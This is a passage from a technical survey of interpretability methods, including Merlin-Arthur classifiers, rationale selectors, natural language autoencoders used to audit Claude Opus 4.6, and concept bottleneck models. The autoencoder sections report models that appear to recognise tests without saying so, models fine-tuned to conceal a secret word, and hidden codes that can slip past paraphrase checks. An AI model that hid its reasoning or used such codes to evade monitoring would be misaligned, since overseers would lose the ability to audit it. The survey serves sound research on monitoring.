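*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a second selector as the adversary. The first selector is called Merlin and the predictor is called Arthur, after a type of proof in computer science where a verifier, Arthur, checks evidence from a powerful but untrusted prover, Merlin. The second selector, Morgana, looks for words that will make Arthur output the wrong label. Arthur doesn't know which selector chose the words and may output "don't know".

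Suppose Merlin picks "The" from positive reviews, and Arthur has learned to output "positive" from it. Morgana can then pick "The" from a negative review, and Arthur gets the label wrong. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to output "don't know" for "The". Merlin then gains nothing by picking "The" and has to pick words that Morgana can't use to mislead Arthur.

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. For each selection, we consider all texts that contain the selected words in the same places and calculate the share that has the same label as the original text. Precision is the average of this share. The share might be 0.8 for "Superb" but only 0.5 for "The", however the selector uses it.

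Two error rates, which researchers can measure on test data, give a lower limit for the precision. Let e be the share of texts that Arthur fails to label correctly from Merlin's words, and let d be the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to output the wrong label, each for whichever class is worse. Then

precision ≥ 1 − e − (κd/α) / (1 − e + κd/(αB))

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one. The number α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on texts where Morgana could use one of Merlin's selections. If Morgana is a weak network, α is small and the guarantee is weak too.

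The last number, κ, measures how much more concentrated a set of features can be in one class's pictures than in the other's. Suppose that six pictures in class A each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six fruits. In class B, six pictures each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence for either class. Yet Merlin can send a fish for A and a fruit for B, and Morgana can exploit this only in the two crowded pictures. Here κ is 6. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that the same dataset defeats the complement predictor, because that adversary also succeeds on only a few pictures.

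With two equally common classes, e = 0.05, d = 0.02 and α = 1, the formula guarantees a precision of 0.93 if κ is 1, but only 0.78 if κ is 10. Nobody can currently calculate κ for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of possible selections per text. A 145-word review has 132 stretches of 14 words, and with κ = 132 the guaranteed precision would be 0.21, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find sets of features as misleading as the fish.

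On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision always stayed above the calculated lower limit. The two values were close when Merlin could select many pixels, but the limit dropped sharply for very small selections. The theory covers only two classes, with one definite label per input. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which adapts the method to concepts, still states the guarantee for two classes.

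An experiment with census records is more relevant to disputes over hiring. The researchers trained a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one fact about each person, and penalised Merlin for sending the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur used these seemingly harmless facts to discriminate successfully. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin sent the person's sex again. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, roughly chance, so the model could no longer discriminate unless Merlin sent the person's sex.

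For this result, Wäldchen and colleagues had removed marital status and relationship from the records. When they left these in, Merlin could use them to communicate sex, because they are correlated with it. The researchers also suggest that an auditor could use its own Morgana to test a company's classifier, although it would have to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin.

### Choosing words without reading the rest

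Oosterhuis and colleagues go further and prevent the selector from reading words that it doesn't select. Their method is called sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR. It works in steps:

1. The selector starts with no words and picks a position.
2. It reads the word there, then either stops or picks another position.
3. It repeats this until it stops or reaches a fixed limit.
4. The predictor outputs a label from all the words the selector has read.

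The selector can't drop a word after reading it. If it always starts with position 12, it first reads "moving" in the film review. It might then read position 8, "superb", and stop. Changing any other word can't affect the result, because neither network read it. This holds for the whole model, which the original design couldn't guarantee.

The price is that the first choice has to be blind. Position 12 holds praise in this review but might hold "the" in another.

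So far, SUWR has been tested on numbers and images. On the artificial datasets, it found the control-flow number every time and ranked positive cases above negative ones more reliably than REAL-X (0.81 against 0.75 on one dataset, where 1 is perfect). On small pictures of clothes, it recognised a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each, and a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one at the top. A fixed starting point is useful for those pictures because the items are always in much the same position, but reviews have no such layout. Each step also runs the selector again, which is slow for long inputs.

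SUWR comes closer than the other repairs to explaining the selector. Users can see the order in which the selector read the words and how the prediction changed at each step. They still can't tell why the network chose position 8 after reading "moving", but they know "moving" was the only word it could have used to make that choice.

### Letting the full text decide

Brinner and Zarrieß drop the requirement that the label come from the rationale. Their single network classifies the full text and, in the same pass, scores every word for each label. These scores form the rationale.

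To train the scores, the method makes two altered copies of each text. One fades out the words with low scores, and the other fades out the words with high scores. The same network classifies both copies. Training rewards scores that lead the network to label the first copy correctly but not the second. The method never trains the network to classify the altered copies better, so the network can't learn a code from them.

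Brinner and Zarrieß conclude that their method "completely bypasses" the dominant selector, which is true in the sense that there is no second decision for a selector to control. The method also partly protects against the "Iran" problem. If the network labels a review negative because of "Iran" and the rationale leaves that word out, the network will still label the second copy negative, which training penalises.

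On film reviews, the model's classification score was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier and at most 0.955 for the other models with built-in rationales. Its comprehensiveness was 0.85, against 0.21 for a model in the style of Lei and colleagues. But training directly rewards something very similar to comprehensiveness, so a good score was to be expected. On a harder set of scientific abstracts, its sufficiency score was 0.088, which was worse than several competitors' scores.

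As with predict-select-verify, every word reaches the decision, so there is no longer a guarantee that words outside the rationale were excluded from it. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) has the same limitation with microscope slides. It leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains a selector to find a few image tiles. The classifier's confidence should stay high when it sees only those tiles and drop when they are removed.

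### A selector that people can read

All of these repairs still use a neural network to select the words. If nobody understands how that selector works, one radical solution is to make it simple enough to understand.

Using a smaller network probably isn't enough to close the gap. Holvoet suggests building the selector from an LSTM, an older and weaker type of network that might not be able to work out the label, but did not test this. However, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* used LSTMs and still found rationales like ". looks", "no", "no". LSTMs are also no easier to interpret than other networks.

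A selector could follow a written rule that users can read, such as passing on every word on a published list of opinion words. For the film review, the rationale would be "slow", "superb" and "moving", and anyone could explain why each word was there. Like the earlier selector that passed on every opinion word, this one encodes a little in the technical sense, but users who know the rule can work out what a missing complaint means.

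Such a rule would lose some accuracy. It can't detect sarcasm, and it would keep "awful" and "lovely" but leave out a later sentence that reverses them. A long review might also contain dozens of listed words, and keeping only some of them would require another rule.

### Whether a selector without a code can still decide

Some of the repairs allow a selector to be dominant without using a code. REAL-X, for example, removes the reward for meaningless signals but still rewards a selector for deciding first. Given the earlier review with three compliments and three complaints, a REAL-X predictor would output "positive" from the compliments and "negative" from the complaints because of what the words mean. The selector therefore does best by passing on whichever set matches the label it expects, whatever that expectation is based on.

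In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, Morgana would pass Arthur the opposite set. To avoid mistakes, Arthur would have to output "don't know" for both sets, so the model would give no label for this review. If no selection from a text can lead Arthur to the wrong label, a dominant selector can't do so either. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in such a text might still turn "negative" into "don't know", but it couldn't produce "positive" as long as the changed review was still negative and still contained no selection that could mislead Arthur.

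With SUWR, a selector can base its choices on "Iran" only after reading the word, which must then stay in the rationale. With the list of opinion words, "Iran" has no influence. Both methods rule out a hidden reason, but neither can have a network read the whole review first and then pick out the most informative words.

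## Natural language descriptions of a model's internal states

Safety researchers also face the problem of rationales when they try to find out what a large language model computes but doesn't write. For each token it processes, the model produces activations, lists of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, proposed a tool that translates such a list into English. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and used the tool to look for problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

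### From an activation to English and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is a short piece of English:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers copy its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
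2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the same layer, reads only the description and outputs an activation.

Let h be the original activation, v the verbaliser and r the reconstructor. The two networks train together to lower the average of

‖h − r(v(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The score is the share of variance explained:

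score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always outputs the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If outputting the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the trained reconstructor has an error of 0.15, it scores 0.7.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the description to be readable or related to the activation's content. They therefore start by training both networks on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each token, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the joint training that follows, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising.

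### Where the comparison with rationales holds

| Select-then-predict model | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| The review | The activation |
| Selector | Verbaliser |
| Rationale | Description |
| Predictor | Reconstructor |
| The label | The same activation, rebuilt |

Both the guarantee and the gap also apply to natural language descriptions. The reconstructor receives only the description, so a good score proves that the description conveys a lot about the activation. But the verbaliser has the whole activation, and its choice of words may convey information beyond their literal meaning.

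The verbaliser writes its description instead of extracting it from the input, so the description can be false. An extracted rationale can still mislead by leaving something out, but its text, such as "acting is superb", is at least in the review.

The verbaliser also has a different target. It doesn't decide a label, so it can't be a dominant selector in the original sense, but a code is more likely to raise its score. A code doesn't help a selector once the plain meaning of a few words is enough to predict the label. A paragraph of plain English will hardly ever be enough to rebuild thousands of numbers exactly, so a code could nearly always raise the verbaliser's score.

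The guarantee is also less useful here. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor at least produces the label that users get. Here, the target model never takes its own description as input, and the reconstructor's output serves only to calculate the score. The description is an after-the-fact explanation that comes with a test, and its value depends on what the test measures.

### The developers' case

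The trained autoencoders in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper recover 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions also led to findings that other methods confirmed, which is better evidence than the recovered variance.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout one description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference:

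new activation = h + scaled version of [r(edited description) − r(original description)]

With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on an older model.

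In a second experiment, the model had to give a random odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and steering with the difference, produced many more odd numbers. The edit never mentioned which number to write, so this result avoids the objection that an edit containing the word "mouse" simply makes the model more likely to write "mouse". However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up on the public version of the model.

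In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They looked for such examples and found them.

The tool also picks up signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 mentioned testing. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and over 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

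The developers acknowledge that the descriptions often include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that this didn't improve with training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, so they advise auditors to look for recurring themes and confirm anything important by other means. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, emphasizes the reconstruction score more, reporting that the text becomes more informative as reconstruction improves.

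### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the score can't show whether a description is true, because the description only has to identify the activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect well enough for police to find him without knowing what he did.

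Their example is a description with two parts. One part identifies the state by the words that trigger it, and the other says what the state does. Suppose the first part already gives the reconstructor everything it can use:

| Description | Score | What the second part adds |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately"; the model is deciding to soften bad news | Same | A true explanation |
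| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" | Same | Nothing |
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately"; the model is estimating the reader's social class | Same | A false explanation |

This case is idealised, because the second part will normally shift the rebuilt activation a little. Šekrst and Geld argue that even then, it gets credit for where it moves the activation, not for being true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested something close to this by deleting single claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score measuring closeness rather than truth would produce both results, since true claims are the closest on average. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test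 claims about the model's reasoning.

They accept the rabbit and reward experiments as evidence that the states affect the output. However, the steering showed this, not the score. Their more serious complaint is that descriptions are easiest to confirm where confirmation matters least. Researchers can check a planned rhyme by steering, but they usually have no known answer to compare with when the description is of a concealed goal or a suspicion of being tested. The changes to the test prompts show that some state responds to the difference between tests and real use, but that state could be a belief about being tested or just a response to prompts that look artificial.

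The objection to the score is sound, but its practical importance depends on how often false claims actually pass. Several researchers have since measured this.

### Flipping one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstruction score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match, and the unedited descriptions reached 0.84. The method changes a single claim in a description to a false alternative and measures how far the score falls. If the score barely moves, the reconstruction didn't depend on that claim.

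Flipping a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims tested. With other cutoffs, the share ranged from 1.6% to 4.2%. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Even so, the score mostly reflected the general topic. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the score, while blanking out the content words preserved 4%.

Like the verbaliser, simple classifiers trained on the same activations could rarely recover specific facts, so much of this detail seems to be missing from the activations. A low score for a specific claim therefore doesn't necessarily mean the verbaliser left out information that the activation contained. The verbaliser apparently invents the missing detail, and the score doesn't penalise this.

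To find out whether the two networks also develop codes, Dingeto trained small language models on artificial stories in which every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and after the point where the verbaliser reads the activation, she juggles and finds a bead. An ordinary autoencoder, which scored 0.94, described this as a story in which Mia is at the market with a mirror, then paints and finds a shell.

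| Claim | Correct word | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. "Paint" is the strangest of the three. The activation comes from before Mia paints anything, so it can't contain that activity, and the word must be conveying something else. It works like the full stop that signalled a positive beer review, except that a reader would take "paint" for a fact about the story.

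Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. Dingeto confirmed them with an independent reconstructor not trained on the verbaliser's output, much as Holvoet used an outside predictor for rationales. With this reconstructor, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 in the story slots that carried codes. True claims still affected its reconstructions, so the drop wasn't just due to the new reconstructor being worse at using the text.

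### Why paraphrasing may miss a code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, and the researchers found little evidence of hidden information. This is good evidence against a code in punctuation, word order or style.

Paraphrasing provides weaker evidence against codes like Dingeto's. A careful paraphrase or French translation of "Mia at the market" still puts Mia at a market, so if "market" is the signal, it may well survive. The disguised model of Zheng and colleagues went unnoticed for a similar reason, because its signal consisted of ordinary, meaningful words.

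So far, nobody has shown that the large autoencoders contain such codes. Dingeto's clearest cases come from tiny models and template stories. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises the closest thing to a swap test on released autoencoders, an experiment by Anurin. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions of another model's activations, but the loss from swapping was equivalent to 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training. An outsider can therefore use most of the information. The loss could come from private conventions or from differences between the two models.

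### Telling a true description from a close rival

An auditor usually knows which conversation a description belongs to, but needs to know whether a particular claim in the description is right. Denamganaï therefore compared two tasks, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and real conversations with chatbots.

In the identification task, the reconstructor had to rank the description of one conversation above descriptions of eight others. It succeeded in all 320 comparisons. In the discrimination task, it had to rank the correct description above copies with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". It did so only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result could be chance.

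The size of the errors shows why. Denamganaï measured the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, and how much each change to the description increased it:

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim falsified | 0.06° |
| Light rewording with every claim preserved | 1.78° |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in new words therefore hurt reconstruction more than a false one in nearly the original words. The test was also lenient, because the reconstructor had access to the real activation, which a human reader never has.

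The 60.2% figure depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the verbaliser's own description is true. These descriptions often contain invented details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, where 50% is the right result. The activation may also not record whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright. But an auditor can't use the score to check the claim in either case.

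Another experiment doesn't need this assumption. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), trained one autoencoder in the usual way and started another from deliberately implausible descriptions. By Denamganaï's account, the two explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible, meaning likely to be right given the text rather than convincing to readers, and only 0.7% of the second one's. Joint training had lowered the first one's figure from 21%. This is the most direct evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct well from inaccurate descriptions.

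### What the descriptions can still reveal

The descriptions can still be useful. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence that they do more than summarize the text the model has just read. They used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, either "moon", "ship" or "snow", and gave them prompts that contained none of the three. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the prompt, and one of the others at no more than 2.8%. The prompt was the same each time, so the word must have come from the activations.

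Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what an auditor could learn from the descriptions. Mossing also worked on the original method. In one test, the language model Qwen3-8B had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

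The researchers also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the error. Another language model then tried to work this out from the description.

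This is close to the kind of claim that Šekrst and Geld say the score can't verify, since it concerns what a state does and not just what it contains. Performance improved only during the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' attempted improvements to the method helped much. They mention another study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which natural language autoencoders were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that a single activation contains little information of this kind.

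Other abilities got worse even as the reconstruction score kept rising. Descriptions became less informative about a book's period and less likely to mention a sensible method for a maths problem. Anthropic's observation that informativeness and reconstruction improve together therefore holds early in training but not always later.

### Remedies old and new

Some proposed repairs closely resemble those for rationales. Dingeto rewarded the verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward went up, but the separate test of single claims showed no improvement, because the verbaliser had only rearranged its sentences. Holvoet's extra loss for rationales also targeted a measure of faithfulness, but it did make the worst runs rarer.

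Bazzani and Mossing used an outside language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. For example, a Korean language club's event was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is harder to get wrong. Using the judge only for the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. But the judge can only check claims about the text and its likely continuation. Its instructions are to neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, which are the claims auditors most need to verify.

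Denamganaï proposes training the autoencoder to prefer true descriptions to similar false ones. This resembles the Merlin-Arthur method, in which the predictor was trained to resist a second selector that was trained to mislead it. The proposal has not been tested, and it would require knowing beforehand which description is true.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbaliser. The designer chooses content in advance, such as a list of words, and adds small classifiers that must be able to read it from the activations during training. This is a little like replacing an opaque selector with a published list of opinion words, since people decide beforehand what has to be visible.

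RECAP worked very well on the artificial stories. For the story about Mia, the new description got the forest and the compass right, and flipping either word lowered the score by over 0.3. The codes disappeared in all five runs, and the model still predicted text almost as well as before. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, 44% of the listed words that the descriptions mentioned were really there, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate classifier that read the activation directly was much more reliable than the description.

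Adding RECAP to a finished model requires further training, and most of its effect disappeared within a few hundred steps when training continued without the extra classifiers. It covers only the chosen content, and it shows what an activation stores rather than how the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

Šekrst and Geld would keep the autoencoder and change how people report its output. They would put claims that identify a state in one field and claims about what the state does in another, marking the second kind as hypotheses until someone tests them by steering. To test a claim, a researcher would edit it and rebuild the activation. If the activation doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment, and compare the result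 with what the claim predicts.

Steering would separate the descriptions "softening bad news" and "estimating the reader's social class", because they predict different behaviour. It would help less with suspected awareness of being tested. A model that behaves better because it has recognised a test may respond to steering in the same way as one that behaves better because the prompt looks artificial.

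## Concept bottlenecks and written reasoning as safety designs

The English descriptions from a natural language autoencoder play no part in the target model's answer. Two other designs, like select-then-predict models, include a readable step in the process that produces the answer. A concept bottleneck model scores a list of concepts that people named in advance and bases its decision on the scores. Other systems write out their reasoning, in words or code, before they answer. Both designs appeal to people who supervise AI systems, because a person can read the step and object to it. How much protection this gives depends on what determined the step's contents.

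### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model for film reviews might use three concepts: good acting, good pacing and a good ending. For "Slow at first but the acting is superb and the ending moving", its first network, the concept predictor, could output 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90. The second network, the label predictor, receives only these three numbers and outputs "positive". In symbols,

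label = q(c), with c = g(x)

where g is the concept predictor and q the label predictor. The guarantee is the same as for a select-then-predict model: q can't use anything except the scores. Fixing the concepts in advance also stops the first network from passing on a full stop. And anyone who disagrees with a score can correct it, say by lowering "good ending" to 0.10, and find out which label results. Researchers call this an intervention.

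But the concept predictor is an ordinary network that reads the whole review. Training determines what a concept's score depends on, even though people choose the concept's name. A model has leakage if a concept's score carries information about the label that the concept itself doesn't. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts the label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage doesn't directly affect the model's performance, so it can be hard to detect.

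*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the label, and I measures how much information one variable gives about another. This is close to the definition of encoding for rationales, except that the size of a score carries the extra information instead of the choice of words.

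### Leakage without a shared code

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage does not require the two networks to train together and develop a code. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the right answer to both questions was always no, and a classifier that used the concepts' true values could only guess.

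In one experiment, the concept predictor was trained first, without the odd-or-even labels, and a second network was then trained to predict those labels from its scores. The second network was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the predictor's boundary between yes and no, so it varies with the shape of the digit even when the correct answer is no for every image. The second network learned to use that variation. Training the networks separately protects FRESH from a shared code, but it doesn't help here, because a score with many decimal places carries extra information even when the predictor wasn't trained to include it.

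Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the label indicated whether at least two of three random numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts only for the first two. If exactly one of those is positive, the label depends on the third. The score reflects how well a model ranks cases with at least two positive numbers above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network given the true yes-or-no values of the two concepts scored 0.875, the best possible with those values. A jointly trained concept model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, at about 0.75 on the same scale.

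### Where bird classifiers get their accuracy

The standard test for these models is a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with concepts such as "curved beak". In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first tested how well the concepts alone identify the species. Given a human annotator's yes-or-no answers to 112 concepts for each photograph, the best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, whereas the published accuracy of concept models is often over 70%.

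To find out where the rest comes from, Saralajew and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with that of a simple classifier trained only on its concept scores. They tested an ordinary concept bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers, though people see only one score. They trained each on two kinds of concept label: the annotator's answers for each photograph, and a majority vote that gives every photograph of a species the same answers.

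| Model and concept labels | Own accuracy | From the scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding, per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Concept bottleneck, per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding, per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

When each photograph is labeled separately, the concept embedding model is 15 points more accurate than it could be using only its displayed scores, so part of its decision bypasses the readable step. The ordinary bottleneck's decision depends almost entirely on its scores, but those scores contain much more information about the species than the annotators' answers do.

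Much of the extra information comes from outside any one small patch of the image. Some of this context is relevant to the concept, which may describe a shape or pattern too large for a patch. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a similar model on species labels and let each concept score depend on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Training this restricted model on the species as well raised that accuracy to 55% but lowered the accuracy of the concepts themselves from 90% to 71%.

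Even the patches didn't tie each concept to the right evidence. With species labels, the model found head concepts in roughly the right place 80% of the time but body concepts only 18% of the time, often because it used the head as a sign of the species and inferred the body from the species. Someone who looks at the wing and corrects the score for "red wing" is therefore changing a number that the label predictor has learned to use as evidence about the head.

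Blurring a body part in the photograph lowered the concept embedding model's score for the matching concept by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A supervisor who watched only the concept scores would have missed whatever changed the prediction in those cases.

The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. Each photograph had only one annotator, who could make mistakes, and a network may detect real differences in the evidence that a yes-or-no label omits. But annotation errors can't explain the bypass or why the scores barely change with blurring.

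### What yes-or-no concepts fix, and what they cost

An obvious repair is to round each score to yes or no, so that the label predictor can't distinguish 0.03 from 0.01. The rounded scores are called hard concepts. Rounding removes information. With labels per photograph, it lowers accuracy by five points for the ordinary bottleneck's scores and by 13 for the embedding model's.

With labels per species, however, rounding lowers accuracy by less than one point, so the information about the species was in the pattern of answers rather than the decimals. A list of 112 yes-or-no answers has 2¹¹² possible patterns, and only 200 are needed to identify every species. Since the training labels give each species its own pattern, a model can recognise the bird first, output that species' pattern, and then look up the species from the pattern. The concepts would all be hard and almost all correct, even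 though the model had decided on the species before producing them. Mahinpei and colleagues likewise found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage can be necessary when the listed concepts don't cover everything the task needs, and that forcing the decision through them alone can badly hurt performance. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is harmless, but want researchers to locate the extra information before they credit a model's accuracy to its concepts. Accepting useful leakage is reasonable for someone who mainly wants a good classifier, but it means a supervisor can't learn every reason for a decision from the listed concepts.

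A low leakage score is meaningful only if a supervisor knows that the model predicts the label from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does, for one training run of each of four designs. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, the embedding model 0.098, a model with probabilistic concepts 0.108, and an energy-based design 0.002. The energy-based model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information about the label. When the label does come from the concepts, leakage measures seem useful. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that theirs strongly predicted how models behave when people correct concepts. They also found substantial leakage in concept embedding models whatever the training settings.

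### Concept bottlenecks for text and language models

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) built a bottleneck that handles text as well as images. Training penalises leakage, and a more flexible label predictor reduces the pressure to pass extra information through the concepts. The method had the lowest leakage scores of those compared. It was also the only one that reliably gained from people's corrections, which is better evidence than the leakage scores because training penalised leakage directly.

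Language models need many more concepts, because they predict every next word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses an additive bottleneck, in which the contributions of internal variables add up to the model's score for an output. Each variable has a card that describes it. Suppose the score for the next word "court" is 5.0, with 2.5 from a variable whose card reads "legal language", 1.5 from "formal tone", and 1.0 from a remainder that has no card. The contributions add up exactly to the score, so nobody has to estimate them.

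The paper separates two claims about such a sum. Causal faithfulness means that the variable really contributed 2.5. Semantic faithfulness means that "legal language" accurately describes the variable, and that the named variables together cover enough of the prediction, with the remainder reported. The architecture can establish causal faithfulness. Leakage is a failure of semantic faithfulness, since a variable with the card "legal language" might also respond to the name of a city. The paper doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model, and the network that computes the variables remains opaque.

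### Translating a question into a program

Written reasoning can also have a guarantee, if something simpler than a neural network carries it out. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model translate each question into a program, which an ordinary interpreter or planner then ran. If a car park has three cars and two more arrive, the model writes something like this:

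```
begin = 3
arrive = 2
total = begin + arrive
```

The interpreter outputs 5. The program fully explains this step, because the interpreter has no other input and follows known rules. A select-then-predict model's rationale explains the prediction step less fully, because the predictor is a black box.

Using Codex, a language model for code, Lyu and colleagues' method was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten datasets. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3%. The exception was a set of general-knowledge questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 63.0%. When the language model had to work out the result of its own program without the interpreter, accuracy fell by about 50 points, so the method's accuracy depended on the interpreter.

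Lyu and colleagues concede that the translation is still opaque, which matters more for some questions than others. Every number in the car park program is in the question, so a reader can check the translation line by line. For "Would a pear sink in water?", the language model supplied a density of 0.6 for the pear and 1 for water, and the solver only compared them. The solver's step is transparent, but the model's choice of 0.6 determined the answer. A model that had already settled on "no" could have written any density below 1 for the pear and got the same result.

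The programs also contain English comments, which the solver ignores. Nothing in the main experiments forced the comments to match the code, so a reader who follows only the comments has no guarantee that they describe what the solver ran.

A faithful program can also rely on false premises. The system correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its program relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. When people checked programs that led to correct answers, they judged over 90% of the maths programs completely correct, but only two thirds of those for general-knowledge questions.

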